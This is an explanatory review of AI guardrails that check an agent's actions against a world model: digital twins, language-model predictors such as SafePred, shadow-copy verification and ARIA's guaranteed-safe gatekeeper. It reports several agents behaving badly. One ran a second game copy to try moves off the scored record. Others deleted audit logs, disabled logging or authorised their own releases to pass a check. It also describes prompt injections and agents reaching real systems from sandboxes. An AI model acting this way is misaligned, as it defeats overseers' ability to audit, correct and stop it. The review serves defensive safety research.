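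In earlier versions of the test setup, the agent sometimes found better information than its own model provided. In one run, it appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. The researchers have since blocked this. A planner with unlimited access to a checking model could use it in the same way, and would then be optimising against both models. To keep the check independent, designers can limit how often the planner queries the checking model and prevent it from editing the parts that represent people's access and stop commands.

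### How engineers argue that a twin is good enough

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of part of the UK's airspace. The researchers use it both to train AI agents to direct aircraft and to test them. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out how they intend to show that the twin is good enough. They use an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence each needs.

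Their main claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data. Fidelity includes completeness (whether it contains every relevant component), resolution (whether it shows each in enough detail) and plausibility (whether it obeys physical laws). The researchers don't yet claim to have met this standard. They leave out safety and security because the twin is currently used only for training and development.

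Neither the main claim nor these definitions require the twin's errors to be unrelated to what an agent has learned. This becomes a problem when the same twin is used for training and testing. Suppose the twin's aircraft climb slightly too fast in certain winds. An agent could learn to send one aircraft across another's path with too little room, and the manoeuvre would appear safe when tested in the same twin. The twin could still be very accurate on average because such winds are rare, but the agent might use the manoeuvre whenever they occurred.

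The twin can predict flight paths with several models, including an established industry model of aircraft performance and one that learns from data. The researchers could train an agent with one and test it with the other. But if both models took their wind data from the same source, an error in that data would affect both models' predictions.

An assurance case could also include the claim that the two models' errors are independent. To test this, the researchers could take the manoeuvres a trained agent prefers, find radar records of real aircraft flying similar ones, and count how often both models were wrong about the same flight. The claim about completeness could also cover oversight. An AI controller might keep every aircraft safely apart but pack traffic so tightly that a human colleague couldn't take over in time. A test in the twin would reveal this only if it included the time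 a person needs to take control.

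## Language models that predict what a computer agent's action will do

Computer-using agents are AI systems that operate software for a user by clicking, typing, running commands and calling other programs. They can delete files, change permissions and send emails, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Nobody can build a simulator for every program and website an agent might open, so several research groups use a second language model as the checking model. Given a description of the screen and the proposed action, this model generates a written prediction of what the action will do.

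Researchers first used this kind of prediction to make web agents more competent. WebDreamer, a system from 2024, used a language model to predict the result of each candidate action on a website, so that the agent could discard the unpromising ones. Newer systems check the predicted result against a safety policy.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its guardrail with "reactive" ones, which judge an action only by the current state of the screen. In one example, an agent has to get a Python project running and changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project may now run, but the package manager and other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. Another example concerns oversight, where an agent that cleans up logs can make later audits impossible.

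Before a task begins, a language model turns the available safety documents into a list of policies. The researchers add a general policy that every action must serve the task. The agent draws up a plan, and SafePred then checks each step:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The predictor receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the policies, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.
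3. It predicts how the screen will change and what the action will mean for the rest of the task, and lists any policies the action would violate.
4. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the predictor explains the problem and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

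For the long-term prediction, Chen and colleagues use a short written judgment instead of simulating later steps, because errors build up in long simulations and an attacker can change the situation partway through. In their prompt, they ask whether the action advances the task, whether it could block later steps and whether it would be hard to reverse. They also ask about immediate changes to permissions and logins, but not about whether people will still be able to inspect or stop the agent.

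Suppose an agent has to free 20 gigabytes on a server and proposes deleting 25 gigabytes of audit logs. The deletion advances the task, and none of the agent's later steps needs the logs, so the general policy gives no reason to object. The question about reversibility might produce a warning. But the deletion will be reliably rejected only if somebody includes a policy that protects audit logs, which is the third condition for detecting an oversight effect.

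The general policy can also count stopping as a violation. In a sample output that Chen and colleagues published, an agent gave up its task after a message planted in a code editor told it to stop immediately. The message was a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The predictor gave the decision to stop a risk score of 0.8, partly because abandoning the task broke the general policy, and correctly advised the agent to carry on. But if an operator typed a request to stop into the same window, the predictor would have little evidence that it was genuine. A stop command should therefore reach the agent through a separate channel that the guardrail cannot overrule.

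### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a newer model, as the predictor. The 100 tasks from OS-Harm take place in desktop programs and cover prompt injections and harm that the agent causes through its own poor decisions. In the 84 tasks from WASP, an attacker has planted instructions on GitHub or Reddit pages.

The researchers compared SafePred with a general safety prompt, a prompt listing the policies, and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also ran on Qwen3-Max. A language model judged whether the agent complied with the policies.

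| Guardrail | OS-Harm: compliance | OS-Harm: task success | WASP: compliance | WASP: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Prompt listing the policies | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred has the best figure in every column. Its largest lead over HarmonyGuard is in task success on WASP, but Chen and colleagues class all of WASP's attacks as short-term risks. The evidence for predicting long-term risks comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks (22 tasks in two versions each), and it is weak. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of them without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also complied in all 44 with the general safety prompt, but then completed only one task.

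Chen and colleagues list a 35% success rate on these 44 tasks, but this appears to be SafePred's overall figure repeated by mistake. Their other numbers imply 11 successes, or 25%, compared with 10 without a guardrail. SafePred's gain on long-term risks was therefore three more compliant runs and one more completed task.

Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label individual actions from recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. A 20-billion-parameter safety classifier from OpenAI scored 89.4% and raised fewer false alarms than either. Since these accuracies differ so little, SafePred's lead in task success probably comes more from the advice it gives after rejecting an action. Without that advice, the agent completed only 15.9% of the long-term tasks.

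The guardrail nearly doubled the number of tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) and roughly tripled the running time. To reduce this overhead, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. With this predictor, compliance on OS-Harm was 94% and task success 23%, only one point higher than with no guardrail. These figures may be too favourable because the training examples also came from OS-Harm.

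### When agents may ignore the prediction

A prediction can be wrong, and an agent can also fail to use a correct one. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separately tests how the system incorporates predictions into its decisions, how reliable the predictions are, and whether they lead to safer actions.

To test ways of using predictions in decisions, the researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no predictor. In the second, it could consult one if it chose. In the third, every action that called for a check had to pass a gate based on the prediction. By default, the same language model acted and predicted. The table shows scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows in which the agent has to stay within set limits on tools, data and information sharing.

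| Acting model | Safety: no predictor | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: no predictor | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

On office work, the gate improved safety for all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points, so these results support predictive guardrails more than the paper's title suggests. However, the gate also lowered the completion score for three of the models and required 6.3 times as many tokens. Results were worse on household tasks in a simulated home, where the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the share fell for the other three models.

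Predictions helped much less when agents could choose whether to consult the predictor. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks. In the office tasks, agents usually changed their next action after a consultation, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of cases for any model, and in none for GPT-5.6-Terra.

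Agents can fail to benefit from a prediction even when it is exact. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, access to a simulator that copied the environment perfectly. The tasks were solving two kinds of grid puzzle, navigating a building and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks, and Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them.

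Average success fell for six of the nine models when the simulator was available. Llama-4-Maverick dropped from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained one or two points. Forcing agents to simulate before acting reduced success further. Runs with more simulator calls also tended to fail more often, though harder tasks may have caused both the extra calls and the failures.

Qian and colleagues found that some agents replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread what the simulation showed. Others tested only the action they already favoured, and the result could reinforce a wrong assumption. The researchers suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them. The experiments measured task success, not safety, but they are a reason not to leave a safety check to the agent's discretion.

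One of Zhao and colleagues' office tasks shows how a prediction can falsely reassure an agent. The agent had drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor about filing it. The predictor forecast no violations, and the agent cited the risk score of zero as a reason to file. But the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

### How reliable the predictions are

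To test reliability, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the next proposed action. Each model had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule, and which rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in office tasks and three in household tasks. The researchers varied how much of the policy they gave the model, and whether it judged the later action directly or first predicted the steps in between.

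The models often had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 break a rule, a predictor that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the violations. Guardrail designers should therefore look at recall, the share of risky actions the predictor flags.

For several models, recall fell sharply beyond the immediate action, though not steadily. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on office tasks was lower at every later step than at the first in all conditions tested. Six actions ahead, with the full policy available, judging the target directly gave better recall than imagining each step, which supports SafePred's choice to avoid long simulations. Recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments.

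Predicting several actions ahead is difficult partly because later actions depend on what the agent decides in the meantime, so the predictor has to forecast the agent's choices as well as the computer's responses. The fourth condition for detection, a long enough simulated period, is therefore particularly hard to meet with this kind of predictor. An agent might switch off logging in its first action and cause harm that nobody can trace in its sixth. A policy against switching off logging would let the check reject this plan without predicting the later harm, because the loss of logging is an immediate effect.

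### Whether a prediction makes the action safer

Zhao and colleagues next altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. In one test with Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced each explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

They take this as evidence that safety can improve without the agent making real use of the prediction. But they had not changed the predictor's "risky" or "safe" labels, so the gate could still block the same actions. The simplest reading is that the gate provided most of the safety and the explanations helped the agent find another way to finish. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, both safety and completion fell when the agent received unrelated text.

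When the researchers also reversed the verdicts, so that the gate blocked actions the predictor considered safe, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

In the most informative test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. They carried out the proposed action there and checked the result against the rules, so the gate's decision was based on the action's exact immediate effect.

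| Acting model | Safety: predictor | Safety: sandbox | Completion: predictor | Completion: sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Gemini-3.7-Flash gained ten points in safety, but the other two models gained nothing. For those two, the guardrail was not limited by how well it predicted the next state. The remaining violations could come from later steps or from rules that the sandbox's checks didn't cover.

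In one simulated household run, a gate blocked a dangerous action but allowed it on the second attempt. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor identified the hazard but scored it 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the gate allowed the pour, which then failed the benchmark's safety check. The predictor's estimate had changed between attempts even though the danger had not. A gate could guard against this by keeping an action blocked until the condition that caused the rejection has changed.

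A sandbox for real software must also be isolated from everything outside it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems.

### Whether a language model adds fidelity

A language model can predict effects on anything people write about, including auditors, backups and approval forms, without a programmer defining them. The first condition for detection is that the checking model contains the oversight variable. A language model can meet this condition more easily than a grid simulator, which has no entry for an operator's alarm software.

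A language model may still have very little information about the particular computer. SafePred's predictor receives a description of the screen and a few recent steps. If a log collector runs in the background and appears in neither, the predictor has no direct evidence that it exists. A digital twin represents fewer kinds of things, but it gets its data about them from the real system.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) gives some idea of what a language model can predict. It compared two kinds of agent that used online tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The ordinary agent called a tool, read the response and decided what to do next. The other agent planned the whole sequence of calls using responses predicted by a language model, then carried out the plan without revising it.

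In the best-scoring version, the score for filling in the tools' parameters correctly rose from 31.3 to 61.0, and every tool call ran without error, compared with 77.7% of the ordinary agent's calls. But the score for fulfilling the task fell from 46.8 to 32.8, probably because a language model can predict the form of a valid request but not the data a live service will return. The ordinary agent made more mistakes, but it could correct them after seeing real responses. The comparison covered 24 tasks and did not measure safety.

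That version used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to plan and to predict, as Zhao and colleagues did in their main tests. Language models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies, and a model checking itself is an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues also paired an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B with predictors from Google and DeepSeek. The gate raised safety by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with these predictors, compared with 8.3 when the agent's own model made the predictions. Using a different model as the predictor is therefore not necessarily better, though this test covered only one acting model, and the predictors differed in ability as well as origin.

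SafePred used a newer model than the agent's, so some of its improvement over the unguarded agent may have come from the advice of a more capable model. This explanation is consistent with the negligible gain in task success with the 8-billion-parameter predictor, but it cannot account for SafePred's lead over HarmonyGuard, which had the same advantage.

On this evidence, such a predictor usually rereads the information the agent already has, with the safety rules in view. This can catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't add facts the agent lacks, as an AC model does for voltage, unless designers also connect the predictor to an up-to-date inventory of services, accounts and permissions.

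### Trying the action on a shadow copy

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to work out an action's effects. The simulated agents plan medical evacuations and supply convoys for armed forces, or handle personal data. The software keeps a structured description of the agent's world: where each record is stored, which data channels are open, where aircraft will fly, and logs of who has authorised or cleared what.

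When the agent proposes a tool call, the software applies it to a shadow copy of this description, checks the result against the rules and rolls the change back. It makes the change outside the copy only if the result passes. No live program runs in the copy, and a check takes about five microseconds on average.

The rules cover combinations of actions that are harmless individually. In one example, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list, whose free text now mentions ammunition. Each step is permissible on its own, but a marked aircraft may not carry ammunition across the line. The check combines the marking's history, the aircraft's position and the cargo list's text, and blocks the crossing.

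Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks of this sort for the evacuation agent. A guardrail that judged each call on its own let six succeed and refused a third of the legitimate runs. The full check stopped all nine without refusing any legitimate run, as long as it also blocked suspected violations. It made no errors in 400 randomised scenarios for each of the two military agents. But the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, and the text check is a list of keywords that an attacker could avoid by rephrasing.

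Another of their experiments closely resembles the case of a planner whose model leaves out what the check protects. A simple program had to deliver a casualty's record as quickly as possible. It knew the travel times but not the rules on who could receive the record. It broke the rules in 77% of 400 runs without the check, and never with it. With the check, it still delivered the record in 85% of runs, usually after trying another destination or obtaining an authorisation. It abandoned the rest because it could not reach any permitted destination.

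The check can also catch some delayed harm without forecasting the agent's later choices. Opening a data channel moves no records by itself, but the software searches the network and refuses to open the channel if a protected record could then reach a forbidden destination. Designers could write a similar rule for oversight. For example, the rule could require every action to leave a working path from the operator to the stop command, and from the agent's tools to a log that the operator can read.

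### What the shadow copy shows about approvals and logs

The shadow copy contains the authority and clearance logs, which are oversight variables, but the rules use them mainly as evidence. For example, one rule allows an agent to send a casualty's record to a partner only if the log contains a recent authorisation for that casualty and that partner. None of the published rules forbids damaging the log.

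Kekatos and colleagues found a weakness in their own system by attacking it. The agent had access to the tools that grant authority, so it could authorise a release itself and then carry it out. The shadow copy correctly showed a new authorisation in the log, followed by a matching release. The release broke no rule, because the system checked whether an authorisation existed but not who had issued it. The researchers now accept only authorisations from someone other than the agent.

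In these tests, a different rule blocked the prohibited transfers anyway because their destination was forbidden. It would not have blocked a transfer to a permitted destination, even if that transfer required a person's approval.

The researchers also found three tools that an agent could use to create, copy or summarise a record in a forbidden location, because the check never applied the location rule to them. Even an exact shadow copy does not help when a tool can produce an effect without the relevant check. The team closed the gap and added a test that tries every tool that can place a record.

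If an agent erased a log entry, the effect would depend on the entry. If it erased an authorisation, the software would refuse later releases, which is inconvenient but safe. If it erased the entry showing that an aircraft carries the protective marking, the rule against ammunition might no longer apply. Kekatos and colleagues avoid this partly by placing the component that records events between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's control. If designers later gave the agent a log maintenance tool, they would need a rule to protect the entries. The nearest existing rule requires permission before an agent deletes the last copy of a record, and it would cover a log only if the system stored the log as a record.

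### Do the benchmarks test damage to oversight?

None of these tests gives a separate score for how well people can still monitor, correct or stop an agent after it has acted.

| Test | What it measures | Coverage of oversight effects |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, long-term tasks | Compliance with safety policies | Includes relevant tasks but doesn't score them separately |
| WASP | Resistance to planted instructions | Not a target |
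| HarnessAudit | Staying within permitted tools, data and information flows | Covers breaches of the agent's own limits, not loss of people's access |
| Household tasks | Physical hazards | Not a target |
| Shadow-copy scenarios | Rule violations across several steps | Tests missing and forged approvals, but not damage to logs |

Among the general benchmarks, OS-Harm comes closest to testing for damage to oversight. Chen and colleagues chose its long-term tasks by four criteria. Two are whether an action makes future problems harder to detect and whether it reduces people's ability to review, audit or correct. Task names such as "revoke permissions" and "user change" suggest that some tasks involve access rights. But the other two criteria cover hidden security flaws and pursuing a measured score instead of the real goal, and Chen and colleagues report one compliance figure for all 44 tasks.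 The unguarded agent broke a policy in only three of them, so the results don't show whether SafePred prevented any damage to oversight. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations.

HarnessAudit measures whether an agent oversteps its permissions, which is also different from whether it changes them. An agent that reads only permitted files and uses only approved tools might still be able to use one of those tools to remove an auditor from the list of people who can see its work. The benchmark would penalise this only if its rules mentioned the auditor.

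A direct test would use ordinary tasks with a tempting shortcut that damages oversight, such as deleting audit logs to free space on a full disk. After each run, the testers would check that oversight still worked by triggering a harmless event and looking for it in the log, signing in with a reviewer's account, and sending the agent a stop command. They would run every task with and without a policy protecting these functions, and read the predictions as well as the verdicts, to see whether the policy or the predictor was at fault when a harmful action passed.

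## Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA gatekeeper

Guaranteed safe AI is a research agenda under which an AI system could act only if a verifier had established, with a proof or a probability bound, that its actions were acceptable in an explicit model of the world. The proof or bound would replace a language model's predictions of an action's effects, which come with no reliable limit on how often they will be wrong.

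In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "genie with a preview", an AI that shows its user the likely result of a command and asks for confirmation before carrying it out. The genie makes the forecast itself, so the user has to trust the genie's forecast. In 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer, proposed an "open agency architecture", in which people and AI systems would build a formal world model together, agree on which outcomes to rule out, and verify an AI's behaviour against both before using it. Dalrymple credits Eric Drexler with the related idea of dividing specification, problem-solving and checking between separate parts of a system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with 16 co-authors, develops the approach into a general framework.

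### What the guarantee covers

The framework combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy π picks the AI's next action based on what the AI has observed so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ assigns each combination of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a range people have agreed to accept.

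The model returns a set of distributions because engineers often don't know the exact probabilities. If a pump fails somewhere between one and three times in 1,000 starts, the verifier has to show that the plan is acceptable at the higher rate.

Engineers can treat people in the same way. Suppose the specification requires a machine to halt within five seconds of a stop command. The verifier can check this for a command sent at any moment, without predicting when the operator will send one. But it can't show that the operator will notice a reason to send the command without a model of what the operator sees and believes.

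The framework needs a world model because most harm depends on an output's effects rather than the output itself. The world model can be simpler than the AI. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### Levels of world models and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
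|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the AI's training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
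| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 makes sense as the top of the scale because some properties don't depend on the world. For example, a correct sorting program returns a sorted list wherever it runs. Yoshua Bengio's version of guaranteed safe AI, which weighs many possible models by how well they fit the data, starts at level 2.

The scale for verifiers is longer:

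| Level | Verification |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Randomised tests generated from templates |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | A method that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
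| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. N-1 analysis of an electricity grid is closest to level 2, because it tests the grid against a standard list of failures. The network verifier Batfish reaches level 9 when it proves that no possible packet breaks a rule.

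A verifier's level measures only how thoroughly it has checked the AI within the model. A level 9 proof in a level 1 simulator could be flawless and still provide little evidence about the real system. Engineers can also use models of different levels in one project, with rigorous models of the sensors and weaker models of the people who use them.

A third scale rates specifications from 0 to 7. SafePred's written policies, which a language model interprets, would be at level 2. A level 7 specification would contain everything humans might want in every context, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that anyone can write one.

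### Sound abstractions

A detailed model can have too many states for a verifier to search. An abstraction merges them into fewer states. It is sound if everything that can happen in the detailed model can also happen in the abstract one, though the abstract model may also allow events that are impossible in the detailed one.

In the example of the ten servers, each server can store 360 minutes of its own log records while the log collector is down. A detailed model would track how many minutes of records are in storage. An abstract model might have only two states, "room left" and "full". A server with 359 minutes of records still has room, so the abstract model must allow "room left" to change to "full" within a minute. If an engineer leaves out this transition because it is rare, a verifier could produce a worthless proof that no records are ever lost.

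To put this formally, let α(x) be the abstract state that corresponds to the detailed state x. Let F(x) be the set of detailed states that can follow x, and G(s) the set of abstract states that can follow s. The abstraction is sound if, for every x:

x′ ∈ F(x) implies α(x′) ∈ G(α(x))

If this condition holds at every step, each path the detailed system can take has a matching path in the abstract model. So if no abstract path reaches a forbidden state, no detailed path does either. The condition in the 2024 paper is more general because it also covers probabilities and lets one detailed state correspond to several abstract ones.

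The abstraction is sound, but it raises false alarms. With only two states, the abstract server can go from empty to full in one minute, so the verifier would reject a harmless plan to switch the collector off for ten minutes. Dividing "room left" into twelve ranges of 30 minutes each would fix this, because the abstract server would then need at least twelve minutes to fill, but it would also give the verifier more states to search.

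A sound abstraction can still leave out oversight. The planner's original model of the data centre contains only load and wattage, so it treats two states as the same if they differ only in whether the log collector is running. If its predictions of load and wattage are right, the abstraction is sound, and anything proved in the model about customer load is true of the real servers.

### When the specification does not mention oversight

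The framework's third criterion requires the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible outcomes where feasible. If the specification requires only that the servers meet demand and keep customer services running, logging isn't relevant to it, and the model can leave logging out. The planner can then get a valid certificate for switching off the log server. The proof contains no mistake, and a higher-level verifier would accept it too.

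This changes if the modellers add one line to the specification requiring the log collector to be running and reachable. The model then has to include every machine, program and network link that the collector depends on, and how the plan affects them over time. Modellers who name the oversight variable therefore also have to meet the other conditions for detecting damage to it.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that allocates computing capacity in a data centre. The specification covers efficiency, legal limits and security, including detecting attempted breaches. The security requirement would protect the log collector if breach detection depended on it, but might not protect the records that operators use to trace ordinary faults. The brief description of the world model includes customers, resource allocation and secured hardware, but no operators or logs. Under the third criterion,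 somebody would have to add to the model whatever breach detection relies on.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose some specifications that directly concern oversight, such as hardware with a remote off switch that provably works and sensors that reveal tampering. They think these may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals aren't. But a proof that the off switch works doesn't rule out a plan that first copies the AI to a machine without one, so the specification would have to require that operators can stop the AI wherever it runs.

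An explicit specification at least makes such gaps easier to find. A regulator can read it, notice that it doesn't mention logs, and object before anyone uses the system. Finding the same gap by inspecting a neural network is much harder.

### How small model errors add up

A correct proof can still fail in practice if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of model error per step and n is the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows unless ε is very small.

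| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most ε when every earlier prediction was right. If engineers know only the overall error rate at each step, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is zero, because every run could contain exactly one error, with the errors spread evenly across the steps.

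These figures are lower bounds, and many model errors are harmless. But it is hard to show that ε is small. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.001%, engineers would need about 300,000 independent test steps without an error. The steps would also have to resemble the ones the planner will choose, or the test may understate ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee for a ten-step approval is 99%. But a hundred such approvals in a row cover 1,000 steps, and the guarantee for the whole period is still 37% if nothing else changes. Short approvals help because each proof is easier and engineers can correct the model with new data between approvals.

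### ARIA's gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, or plan, proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that would let another AI operate only within agreed limits. The plan aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9. Of these verifier levels, only 8 and 9 meet the paper's threshold for strong guarantees.

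The workflow has five stages:

1. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification. Teams of people audit the model.
2. Developers train an AI controller to perform the task in a way that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and produces a certificate.
4. A simple proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. Developers can use any counterexamples to train the controller further.
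5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If verification fails, a backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple proposes measuring harm against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose that in 1,000 equally likely scenarios, a worker gets hurt in 20 without the controller and in 12 with it, including nine where the worker gets hurt either way. The controller prevents 11 injuries and causes three. The specification counts only the three it causes, so a limit of 0.1% would rule the controller out even though it reduces injuries overall.

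With this baseline, a specification can forbid a controller to switch off a working alarm if it counts the loss of an alarm as a harm. But it still allows the controller to leave a broken alarm unrepaired. FirstEnergy's alarms had already stalled when its lines began to fail in 2003, so a controller that kept operating without them would not have reduced oversight compared with doing nothing. A requirement that alarms always work would cover both cases.

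### How a certificate works

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Suppose a controller may switch off the log collector to save power, but only when no records are waiting. It must begin restarting the collector as soon as the servers have stored 300 minutes of records, and a restart takes at most 20 minutes. The verifier has to establish that the servers' storage, which holds 360 minutes of records, never fills up.

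Trying every possible schedule would take a long time. A certificate could instead state that x + r never exceeds 320, where x is the minutes of records waiting and r is the number of minutes the collector still needs to get running. The checker only has to look at three cases:

- While the collector is off, x is at most 300 and r is 20.
- During a restart, x rises by one each minute and r falls by one, so their sum stays the same.
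- While the collector is running, r is zero and x falls.

Since r is never negative, x never exceeds 320. The difficult part is finding the expression x + r. An AI can do this, and nobody has to trust it, because a wrong expression would fail one of the checks.

However, the checker cannot test the 20-minute figure, which is an assumption in the world model. If a restart takes 90 minutes, the storage fills after 60 and the servers lose records.

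The world model may not be an independent check on the controller, because Dalrymple plans to adapt copies of one general AI model to write the world model, search for proofs and control the system. Shared errors in the proof search do little damage, since the checker rejects invalid proofs. But if the copies share a tendency to leave out logging, both the controller and the world model used to check it can omit logging. Human auditors would then be the main protection, and they would have to look for missing variables as well as incorrect equations.

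### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor watches for signs that the world model's assumptions have failed. In the logging example, it could time each restart. If the collector is still down after 20 minutes, the servers hold up to 320 minutes of records and have room for at least 40 more. A backup controller could use this time to move the collector to another server, which takes a few minutes.

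If the storage held only 322 minutes, the certificate would still be valid, but the monitor would raise the alarm too late for the backup to work. The proof therefore needs to include the switch to the backup. The programme's later thesis describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as a single system.

Switching off the AI is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup controller to steer it to a stop. The backup can be slower or less efficient than the main controller, but it has to meet the safety specification in a wider range of conditions.

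A monitor can compare the model only with the data it receives. If a plan disconnects a sensor, the monitor might keep using the last normal reading, so missing data should also trigger the backup. The specification should protect the monitor's data and its ability to hand over control, just as it protects the operators' access.

Approvals that expire are another way to stop an AI. If nobody renews the approval, the system shuts down or moves to a safe state, even if a plan has blocked the operators' stop command. Automatic rollback on a router works the same way. Expiring approvals work only if the AI can't extend its own approval or tamper with the timer.

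### How the programme changed

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on the AI systems that would write models and search for proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, this money was to go to a single non-profit organisation, and ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals.

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled this part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted would probably arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA moved the money to the software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

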